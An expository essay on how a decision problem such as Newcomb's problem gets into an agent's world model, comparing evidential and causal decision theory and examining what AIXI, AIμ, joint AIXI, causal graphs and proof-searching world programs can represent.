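# Stating a decision problem to an agent: through its observations or in its own world model

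## What a decision problem contains and how an agent comes to have it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things the agent does not control or know. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. A decision problem consists of a set of available actions, a description of how outcomes depend on them, and a value for each outcome. Theorists usually write such problems down from outside, as a short story with a table of payoffs, and then ask which action is best according to a given theory.

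An agent chooses by consulting its world model, which is its own representation of how its observations and rewards arise, including its uncertainty about this. It does not have access to the theorist's description of a decision problem, so the problem has to be in its world model before the agent faces it. This looks easy when the agent is human, because somebody explains the rules, but it is much harder when the agent is formally defined. A theorist can easily end up testing such an agent on a different problem from the one they described.

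### Actions, states, outcomes, probabilities, values

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, sets out the parts with an example that he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A dinner guest must bring one bottle of wine and cannot remember whether the hosts will cook chicken or beef. The actions are bringing red and bringing white. The states are chicken and beef: facts outside the guest's control that settle what each action leads to. The outcomes are having the right wine and having the wrong one. The guest thinks chicken 60% likely, values the right wine at 10 and the wrong wine at 0. The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are:

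EV(red) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

EV(white) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the guest should bring white.

All of this presupposes an ontology, meaning the kinds of things an agent's model can represent and the terms in which it represents them. "Bring red" is an action for a guest who thinks in terms of bottles. For a robot that outputs motor currents, the actions are currents, and something else must connect a pattern of currents with a bottle. Mullen argues that even for people, the agent's own perspective determines her options, which are typically decisions she is certain she can make. States depend on the ontology too, since a guest whose model does not distinguish chicken from beef has no state to assign the 60% probability to. Values apply to outcomes as the agent represents them, so an agent built to care about a number on a reward channel cares about wine only as a way of changing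 that number.

A poor choice of states can lead to a bad decision even when every entry in the table is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His table has "pass" and "fail" as its states, which treats the result as fixed even though studying changes his chance of passing. States have to be independent of the actions, and Newcomb's problem raises the question of what kind of independence this means.

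### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A player stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, often called Omega, examined the player and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. It can no longer change what the boxes hold. In the version used here, its forecasts are right 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

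| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the player to choose the action whose occurrence would be the best news about the outcome. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the action. If the player takes one box, the forecast was probably "one box", and the million is probably there:

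EV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EV(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT takes one box. (Readers who check these figures against Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper that proposes a rival to both standard theories, will find $999,000 for one-boxing at one point. That is a slip; a little further on the same product comes out at $990,000.)

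Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the player to choose the action that would cause the best expected outcome. Nothing the player does now can reach back and fill the box. The probability that the box is full, call it p, is therefore the same in both lines:

EV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EV(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For any p, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. If p is 0.5, one-boxing yields $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. A player who knows that they follow CDT will expect the predictor to have predicted two-boxing, and so will set p near 0.01. At p = 0.01 the payoffs are $10,000 and $11,000, so the player still takes both boxes.

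It is easy to confuse what CDT computes with what its followers earn. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates that players who follow CDT earn $11,000 on average, while those who follow EDT earn $990,000. One-boxers rest much of their case on that gap. Two-boxers have a good reply, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is inside. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The player knows this advice without hearing it, and it seems strange to act against it. On this view, the one-boxers are rich because somebody put them in front of a full box. Philosophers have not settled the matter in more than fifty years.

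The disagreement also doesn't require a nearly infallible predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that if R is the predictor's accuracy, EDT prefers one box whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which means whenever R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about people, and by this calculation a consistent follower of EDT would certainly leave the $1,000 behind.

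The point about states returns here in a sharper form. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) sets the table above beside another, in which the columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Filled in, it looks like this:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

When the states are "correct" and "mistaken", two-boxing is no longer better in every column, even though no fact about the boxes has changed. The columns have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 whichever action the player takes, so the weighted average is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT and CDT differ over whether these states are allowed. EDT allows them because it requires only that states be probabilistically independent of the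 actions. CDT requires causal independence, which these states lack because the player's choice makes an already fixed forecast right or wrong. CDT's table must instead use the forecast itself as the state. An agent could not draw up that table if its model contained the boxes and payouts but nothing corresponding to an earlier forecast.

### The puzzle, the situation and the informed situation

Three activities go by the name of "facing Newcomb's problem", and only one of them is Newcomb's problem.

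A student who reads the story in a seminar and writes "one box" has solved a puzzle about the story. Her possible actions were the answers she could write, and she could gain a grade or the approval of the class. The same is true of a program trained to give the answers its trainers reward when it reads a decision problem. It may do this very well without ever having faced the boxes, and its answers need not match what it would do if it faced them.

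Someone could also walk into the room with the boxes without having heard of a predictor, even though the predictor has examined him and the contents of the opaque box depend on its forecast. He is in the situation the story describes, but all he sees is $1,000 and a closed box that might hold anything. Whatever probability he gives to the closed box containing a million dollars, it does not change with the action he considers, since he knows of nothing that would link the two. EDT's calculation then matches CDT's, and both put two-boxing $1,000 ahead. The theories' famous conflict disappears because it depended on what the player believed.

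Newcomb's problem is the remaining case, in which the player is in the situation and knows it. The standard statements of the problem include this knowledge explicitly. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has "The agent knows all these features of his decision problem". Neal lists the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, and one of them is that players believe they know the whole setup, including the predictor's accuracy, on evidence strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being wrong.

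Neal also requires that, given the action the player takes, nothing else she knows changes her probability that the forecast is right. His example of a failure is a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle named Cassandra predicts contestants' choices with 99% accuracy. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at somebody for taking a single box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story is written to make readers laugh at her, but Neal points out that she could work out beforehand that the box was empty, because she knew what Cassandra knew about her and how philosophy students choose. The opaque box was in effect transparent to her, and in that case defenders of EDT and CDT widely agree that she should take both.

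His attempt to fix the story shows how easily the condition fails. Suppose she has just begun her studies after a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what philosophy students think about boxes. Then she cannot deduce the contents. But she may suspect that Cassandra's record with ordinary philosophy students is weak evidence of how well Cassandra can predict a former intelligence officer, and so not apply the 99% figure to herself. High accuracy helps somewhat, because it is harder to believe you are an exception when the predictor errs once in ten thousand cases than when it errs once in ten. Still, EDT's formula uses the player's own probability, which need not match the predictor's accuracy.

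If the agent knows too little, Newcomb's problem becomes a choice between a sum of money and the same sum plus a thousand dollars. Knowing too much, or the wrong sort of thing, can have the same effect. In each of these cases, the boxes, the amounts and the predictor's accuracy are still as the story describes them.

### Two ways of stating a problem to an agent

If the player must know the rules, somebody has to get them into the player's world model. There are two ways to do it.

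Direct specification states a problem by writing it into the agent's world model. Yudkowsky and Soares do this to compare decision theories. They imagine agents who follow each theory exactly, write down the probabilities each agent assigns in Newcomb's problem, add a causal diagram for CDT, and compute the choice. They say explicitly that the probabilities and the diagram describe the agent's model of its situation, not the situation itself. Nobody has to convince the agent of anything, because the theorist stipulates its beliefs.

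When a problem is stated through observations, the agent must infer from them that the problem holds. Human players always learn of a problem this way. They hear the host's explanation, and perhaps an assurance that the host is honest, as sounds that they have to interpret and decide whether to believe. A record of earlier games or a look at the predictor's equipment also gives them only observations to interpret.

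A programmer can, for example, write the rules of chess into a program, so that it has them before its first game. A learning program might instead get only a stream of board positions and final results, and have to infer the game from these. Either program can end up with the wrong game. Whether a player may castle depends on whether the king and the rook have moved earlier, so if the first program's model holds only the current placement of the pieces, it can't express the rule. The programmer will have to leave castling out or approximate it, and the program will play a slightly different game, even if it plays that game perfectly. If nobody castles in the games the learning program sees, those games fit both chess and a version without castling, and which of the two it settles on depends on its initial assumptions.

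Either way of stating a decision problem works only if the agent ends up facing the problem that was intended, and this has to be checked before judging how well the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that one could give an agent a model in which it is playing checkers when it is really playing chess, and we would then learn little from its moves about its skill at deciding. Likewise, if an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because its model contains no predictor, its choice is not evidence for or against the decision theory it follows.

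An agent can have the right probabilities and still fail the test. A player might believe that the opaque box starts out full, and that a trapdoor under it, which works correctly 99% of the time, drops the million if the player reaches for the transparent box and stays shut otherwise. For this player, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT's expected values are also the same. But here the choice causes the contents, so CDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. The payout probabilities leave out a part of Newcomb's problem, the stipulation that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

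Some cases are harder to sort. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that the right computation is enough for consciousness) the player could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she may be the simulation, her choice may cause the box to be full, and CDT recommends taking one box. He grants that this might seem to violate the problem's conditions. That depends on whether the player is meant to be sure that the predictor has already filled the box, and the usual wording suggests that she is.

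The trapdoor causes more trouble for an agent that learns from its own actions and their results, as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does. A long record of payouts would look the same to the agent under either arrangement, so it would need another kind of evidence, or a prior leaning, to believe there is a predictor.

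## What AIXI can represent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is a good test for the two ways of stating a problem because its definition fully determines what it can believe, so one can check whether any of its possible beliefs has the required content. This is harder with a person, who may understand the story of the boxes and the predictor in ways that nobody can inspect.

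### The exchange of actions and percepts

Time is divided into cycles numbered 1 to m. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The reward can be 0 in most cycles. An agent that plays chess might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. The actions and percepts so far make up the history, and a policy gives the agent's action for every possible history.

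Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two computers connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other can't access, so the environment receives nothing from the agent except the actions it has written. This differs from Newcomb's problem, in which Omega examines the player before she chooses.

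### Programs, weights and elimination

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one. Each hypothesis is a program q for a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer. The program takes a list of actions and computes a list of percepts, so it specifies what the agent would perceive under every course of action, including those it never takes. Random environments need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs behaves like a random environment.

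Before the first cycle, each program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. One more bit halves the weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s. Imagine that somebody feeds a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of 10 bits will come up with probability 1/1,024. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

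ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum over all programs p whose output begins with x

Strictly, the sum counts only minimal programs, so padding a program with useless bits adds nothing. Because short programs contribute most, strings that follow a simple rule get high probability. Solomonoff's programs run without input, since his predictor takes no actions. AIXI uses the same weighting, but its programs take the agent's actions as input.

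AIXI learns by discarding, after each percept, every program that would have output something else in response to the actions taken so far. The remaining programs keep their weights, so each one's share of the total weight goes up.

AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

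aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) of all programs q that make the machine U output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ as input. The percepts before cycle k are already part of the history, so the sum excludes programs that contradict them. The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Each Σ to the left of the bracket averages over the possible percepts in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for a cycle, given everything that will have happened by then. The dots stand for the cycles between k and m. The "arg max" at the front means that AIXI outputs the action that achieves the maximum, rather than the maximum value.

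Σ and max alternate in the same order as percepts and actions. For each percept it might receive in the current cycle, AIXI plans a separate action for the next one.

AIXI is uncomputable, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats this as the main difficulty with it, although approximations exist. Hutter reports that one approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

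### Three programs and two buttons

Suppose AIXI has two buttons, left and right, and runs for two cycles. Its only observation is a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose also that there are three programs instead of infinitely many, which is enough to show the arithmetic. AIXI presses left in the first cycle and receives a reward of 1.

| Program | Length | Pays for left | Pays for right | Weight before (share) | Weight after (share) |
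|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-pays | 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 1/4 (57%) | 1/4 (80%) |
| Right-pays | 3 bits | 0 | 1 | 1/8 (29%) | 0 |
| Both-pay | 4 bits | 1 | 1 | 1/16 (14%) | 1/16 (20%) |

Why did it press left? If left pays, which it does in Left-pays and Both-pay, AIXI can press it again and collect 2 in total. If left does not pay, Right-pays must be the true program, and AIXI can switch and collect 1. The equation gives

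left first: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16) + 1 × 1/8 = 3/4

right first: 2 × (1/8 + 1/16) + 1 × 1/4 = 5/8

The three weights add up to 7/16, so these values must be divided by 7/16 to get the expected rewards, which are about 1.71 and 1.43. Hutter leaves out the division because it cannot change which value is larger.

In the second cycle, left gives a reward of 1 for certain and right gives 1 with probability 20%. AIXI presses left again and would keep doing so for as long as it lived, so it would never find out whether the right button also gives a reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it could have taken instead. This is awkward for an agent that is supposed to learn a decision problem, since any decision problem includes what the other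 action would have led to.

### Percepts cannot depend on later actions

Every environment that AIXI considers satisfies the chronological condition: a percept may depend on earlier actions and on the present one, but never on later ones. In symbols, an environment ν (the Greek letter nu) gives each sequence of percepts a probability for each sequence of actions, and

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for every n > t

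The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment takes as input. In Hutter's picture, the condition follows from the tapes, since the environment cannot read an action before the agent writes it.

Suppose AIXI chooses between the two boxes in cycle 5, and a camera shows it the inside of the opaque box in cycle 3. No environment that AIXI can represent makes the picture depend on that later choice. The picture can depend on earlier behaviour, so a program may well contain a forecaster that watches AIXI's first few actions and fills the box accordingly.

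Without the camera, the payout in cycle 5 is the first percept that reveals the contents, and it may depend on the action in cycle 5. A program that pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing is therefore admissible. But because it computes the payout after reading the action, it is more like the trapdoor under the box than like Omega, who fills the boxes before the player moves.

### The reference machine

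The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the machine U fixes the language. U is called the reference machine. There are infinitely many possible reference machines, and each assigns its own weights to the same environments.

The differences are limited because every universal machine can imitate every other. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes how a fixed prefix in front of a program makes one machine treat the rest as the other machine would. If the prefix is 10 bits long, moving to the new machine lengthens any program by at most 10 bits and reduces any hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of 1,024.

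For an agent that only predicts, such a factor hardly matters in the long run, because the agent's predictions don't affect the data it receives and a long record outweighs any fixed factor. The factor can matter when the record is short. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any short sequence and any continuation, someone can find a machine that predicts that continuation. The treatise suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the sequence so that the predictor never has to work from a short record.

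AIXI is worse off, because its own actions determine what data it gets. If the lengths of Left-pays and Right-pays in the example are swapped, so that Right-pays has 2 bits and Left-pays has 3, AIXI presses right first. If both buttons in fact pay, it will press right for the rest of its life, whereas under the old machine it would have pressed left. AIXI loses no reward in this case, but a lifetime of experience has not removed the machine's effect.

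Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave absurdly, and that no theorem can limit the effect of this choice in the way that is possible for Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter's 2003 statement that AIXI depends "slightly" on the machine was therefore too optimistic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers admitting only "natural" machines, for instance those with short prefixes to and from some standard machine, but finds that this only shifts the problem to choosing the standard.

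AIXI's prior is defined only once someone has chosen a universal Turing machine, but the set of environments it can represent is the same for every choice.

### The agent that already knows: AIμ

Hutter builds up to AIXI from a simpler agent, AIμ, that knows its environment from the start. The letter μ (mu) stands for the true probabilities of percepts given actions. AIμ plans exactly as AIXI does, with μ in the place of the weighted sum over programs:

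aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) μ(oₖrₖ…oₘrₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ)

This is the formal counterpart of being told the problem outright. If the true environment is Right-pays and AIμ is given it as μ, AIμ presses right twice and collects 2. AIXI, under the original machine, presses left first and gets nothing, then presses right and collects 1. It collects less because it has to discover which button gives reward. Hutter shows that over longer lifetimes AIXI's predictions of the next percept converge to those of μ whenever μ is computable. Its behaviour need not converge, for the reason the buttons illustrate.

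AIμ may know more than AIXI, but its knowledge has the same form. The theorist who writes μ must supply the probability of each percept given each action the agent could take. This is straightforward for chess, but *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that it is unclear which probabilities to supply for Newcomb's problem. The theorist could give a full box probability 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, as EDT would calculate, or the same probability p for both, as CDT would. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is correlated with the action but not caused by it, and μ has only one number per action and percept to represent this.

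AIμ will then one-box or two-box depending on the numbers the theorist put in μ, so its choice reflects the theorist's judgement about Newcomb's problem rather than its own. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this format cannot properly express the problem, although it can express either school's answer.

### Joint AIXI

Neither AIXI nor AIμ assigns any probability to its own actions, because an environment ν gives only the probability of a percept given an action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define an alternative, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its hypotheses predict the entire history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Joint AIXI starts from Solomonoff's prior over such sequences and chooses actions by the same kind of planning as AIXI.

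Its hypotheses have opinions about what the agent will do, and so the agent's action is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Write w(ν) for the share of hypothesis ν after the history so far, and ν(a) for the probability that ν gives to the action a at this point. Joint AIXI's probability for the next percept e, if it takes a, is

P(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × [ν(a) / P(a)] × ν(e | a), with the sum over all hypotheses ν

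where P(a) is the average of ν(a) over all hypotheses, each counted according to its share. The factor in square brackets is the whole effect of conditioning on the action. It raises the share of hypotheses that expected a and lowers the share of those that did not. An agent that feeds the action in as input, as AIXI does, uses the formula without that factor, and its hypotheses keep the shares they had before it acted.

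Newcomb's problem shows how the factor can change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, each with a share of 0.5. In "full", the opaque box holds the million and the agent will one-box with probability 0.99. In "empty", the box holds nothing and the agent will one-box with probability 0.01. P(one box) is then 0.5. Conditioning on one-boxing multiplies the share of "full" by 0.99/0.5, giving 0.99, while conditioning on two-boxing reduces the share from 0.5 to 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. If it treats the action as an input instead, the share of "full" stays at 0.5 for either action. The expected payoffs are then $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, so it takes both boxes.

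These are the figures that EDT and CDT give, respectively. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory. This kind is slightly short-sighted because it conditions on the agent's actions up to the present one but not on those the agent intends to take later.

The extra factor is sometimes undesirable. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and harmless, and most people would do it. But hosts of the parasite pet kittens more often, so an agent that conditions on its action treats petting as evidence that it is infected, and refrains.

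Predicting itself is also not enough for an agent to represent a link between its choice and the boxes' contents that does not run through its action. Self-AIXI predicts itself, but, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, it keeps one set of hypotheses for its policy and another for its environment. If the two sets are independent, the agent can learn about its policy from an action, but not about the boxes. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting predictions are the same as AIXI's, up to a constant factor. To represent the link, a single hypothesis has to cover both the choice and the contents. Joint AIXI has such hypotheses, but Wyeth and Hutter also report negative results about how well it learns with them.

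### An inventory

The things AIXI's model contains can now be set against the things in Newcomb's story.

| In the story | In AIXI's model |
|---|---|
| Taking one box, taking both | Two action symbols, which every program receives as input |
| The sight of the boxes, the host's explanation | Observations |
| The money | A reward, if somebody has wired the payout to the reward channel |
| The boxes | No term of their own; perhaps some part of a program's working |
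| Omega and its forecast | No term of their own; perhaps some part of a program's working |
| The player | Nothing |

Hutter writes, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs." A long enough program could simulate, atom by atom, a room containing two boxes and a machine that makes forecasts. But AIXI uses only the percepts that the program outputs. Its definition doesn't specify which parts of the computation represent the boxes and the predictor, or where to find them.

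The last row of the table describes the most serious limitation for Newcomb's problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and has no need to think about himself. It calls such agents dualistic. The comparison is accurate for chess or Pacman, which respond only to the player's moves. A program that AIXI considers can include a robot whose arms obey the action symbols, and a simulated Omega could study the robot's arms and everything the robot has done so far. But Omega could not run AIXI to see which symbol comes next, because every program AIXI considers is computable and AIXI is not.

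## Writing the problem into the agent's model

None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain a predictor that runs AIXI, but a theorist who specifies a problem directly can use another format. Decision theorists mostly use payoff tables, causal graphs, world programs, and sequential environments with hidden states. Newcomb's problem can be written in all four, but the agent's choice depends a good deal on how the theorist fills in the details.

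### Payoff tables

*Language-based Decisions* (2021) describes the classic framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an action is a function from states to outcomes. For each way the world might be, the function gives what happens if the agent performs the action. Newcomb's problem needs two such functions, one for each row of its payoff table.

The agent also needs a probability for each state, and the theorist faces the same choice as when specifying μ for AIμ. Assigning the same probability to a full box whatever the agent does favours CDT, while letting that probability vary with the action favours EDT.

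A table also can't show how the probabilities came about, so it can't distinguish the predictor from the trapdoor under the box. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs a format that can express it.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph divides a world model into nodes, with arrows for the causal connections between them, as Soares explains in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. Everitt and colleagues use a small graph with three nodes: a hidden state s, the action a and the percept e. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, so that

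P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

In their encoding of Newcomb's problem, s is "full" or "empty", each with probability 0.5. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, P(one box | full) is 0.99 and P(one box | empty) is 0.01. The contents and the action together fix the payout. EDT and CDT both use this graph and differ in one factor:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

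Both sums run over the hidden states. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and stands for an intervention, which sets the action to a and ignores all arrows into it. Soares gives the example of someone who has surgery on the lines of his palm to get a better destiny. Even if the lines carried information about his fate, changing them would not change his fate.

By Bayes' rule, P(full | one box) is 0.99, so EDT arrives at its usual figures and takes one box. CDT leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5 and takes both. (The paper prints 500,500 in one place for CDT's value of taking both, but its later tables have the correct 501,000.)

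The graph can express causal structure, which the table could not. For the trapdoor, the theorist draws an arrow from the action to the contents of the box. Intervening on the action then changes the contents, so CDT takes one box.

The three-node graph is still an odd picture of the story, because it has an arrow from the contents of the box to the player's choice, although the hidden money doesn't cause her choice. A more faithful graph would add a node for the player's disposition, with one arrow to the forecast and another to the action. This wouldn't change either calculation, because EDT uses only the probabilities, which stay the same, and CDT ignores arrows into the action. The extra node would matter for evaluating an intervention on the disposition.

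A similar proposal came up in the discussion of Nate Soares's *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), which argues that people face problems like Newcomb's whenever knowledge of how they will decide leaks out and others act on it. One of its examples is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and if she acts boldly the interviewers laugh at her, which costs her the equivalent of $10. But a candidate who knows she will act timidly looks shy, and one who knows she will act boldly looks confident.

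Let p be the probability that she has already made a confident impression. A candidate who follows CDT during the interview calculates

EV(timid) = p × $100,000

EV(bold) = p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $10

Acting timidly is never worse, so she acts timidly. She looked shy when she came in because she is the sort of person who reasons this way. Soares traces the failure to CDT's assumption that anything causally unconnected to the action is also logically unconnected to it.

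A commenter instead blamed the graph, and thought that CDT would do well once the part of the agent that models the physical world supplied the right connections. The commenter gave two cases with the psychologist Paul Ekman as an imperfect predictor. In the first, Ekman reads everything the player has written about decision theory up to a certain date and then fills the boxes. In the second, he watches the player's face while she chooses which of two buttons to press, but he can't see the buttons. The commenter would draw an arrow from the player's present thinking to the forecast only in the second case. For a game against a perfect copy of oneself, the commenter would draw an arrow from one's own choice to the copy's, since nothing justifies treating the two as independent.

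Soares agreed that an agent with the right graph can intervene on its action and get the right answer. But he objected that the arrow between the copies isn't causal in the usual sense, because neither choice affects the other. An agent needs some rule for drawing such arrows, and Soares considers that rule part of its decision procedure, so an agent that follows it is using more than causal decision theory.

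In the interview problem, suppose the graph has a node for the candidate's resolve, bold or timid, with arrows to her demeanour and to her behaviour in the room. The graph is statistically correct, since it represents demeanour and behaviour as correlated through a common cause. If she intervenes on her behaviour, acting timidly is still the better choice. If she intervenes on her resolve, being bold yields $100,000 and being timid yields nothing. So even a statistically correct graph doesn't determine which node the agent sets when it decides. The commenter accepted a version of this point, and advised against intervening on a node unless the model was built for intervention there.

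The remaining dispute is partly about what should be called "CDT", but it still matters for direct specification. A theorist who draws the graph and marks one node as the action has already made the choice the two sides disagree about, and the agent only calculates the result.

### World programs

A theorist can also write down a program that computes the outcome, in which the agent's own decision procedure appears as a subroutine, and leave it to the agent to work out how the outcome depends on its choice. Vladimir Slepnev does this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Slightly rewritten, his Newcomb's problem is

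```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + 1000
    return opaque
```

The function agent() returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The program calls it twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice. Everything is deterministic, the predictor is never wrong, and the agent can read the source code of both functions.

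The agent can't find out what happens by running world(), because world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. Slepnev's agent instead searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U.

Both proofs are easy here. If agent() returns 1, the first line puts a million in the opaque box, the test for taking both boxes fails, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box is empty, the test succeeds, and world() returns 1,000. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1. It never needs to examine its own source code, only the places where world() calls agent().

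The reason this works is less obvious. The agent returns 1, so "agent() == 2" is false, and in logic a false premise implies anything. The statement "agent() == 2 implies world() == 10,000,000,000" is therefore true. If the agent proved this, it would take both boxes, expecting ten billion dollars.

Suppose it did. It would then return 2, which would make the premise true, and the proof would establish that world() returns ten billion. But anyone can run the program with 2 in place of the calls and see that it returns 1,000. The agent's axioms would have proved a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, the search never turns up such a proof. The agent can't use this argument itself to conclude that it will return 1, because it would have to prove its own axioms consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind can't do that. Its ignorance of its own choice is what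 lets it consider both. (In some problems an agent of this design can still act on a misleading proof, the five-and-ten problem being the standard example.)

A commenter asked what advantage the proof search has over replacing every call to agent() with a constant, running the program for each constant, and keeping the constant that gives the best result. Slepnev admitted that it has little advantage in such simple worlds, and called the algorithm completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider what it could do. The search does help when the predictor is a different program that provably gives the same answer as the agent.

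Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, develops that case. In one of his versions, the world receives the agent's action as a parameter, and a separate program computes the forecast:

```
def world(action):
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return opaque + (1000 if action == 2 else 0)
```

Here predictor() always returns what agent() returns, though its code may look nothing like the agent's. An agent that assumes it controls only the parameter will treat predictor()'s output as a fixed number. Taking both boxes then adds $1,000 whatever that number is, so the agent takes both. The predictor has forecast this, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that proves that the two programs have the same output takes one box and gets $1 million. The world computes the same thing in either case, but the parameter can lead the agent to overlook the forecast.

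Nesov concludes that the agent should use the definitions of itself and of the world to infer how the outcome depends on its decision, and that the theorist should not state this dependence. If a problem comes with an explicit parameter, he recommends substituting agent() for it and working out all the dependencies from scratch. In the dispute about graphs, this means that the agent infers the arrows itself.

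This is a problem for anyone who sides with CDT. If a trapdoor under the box sensed the player's choice without error, the program would also compute the contents from agent(), and the code could be identical to the code for Newcomb's problem. The order of events, which causal graphs could express, has no effect on what Slepnev's agent proves. A two-boxer considers that order decisive, so he can fairly complain that the program leaves it out.

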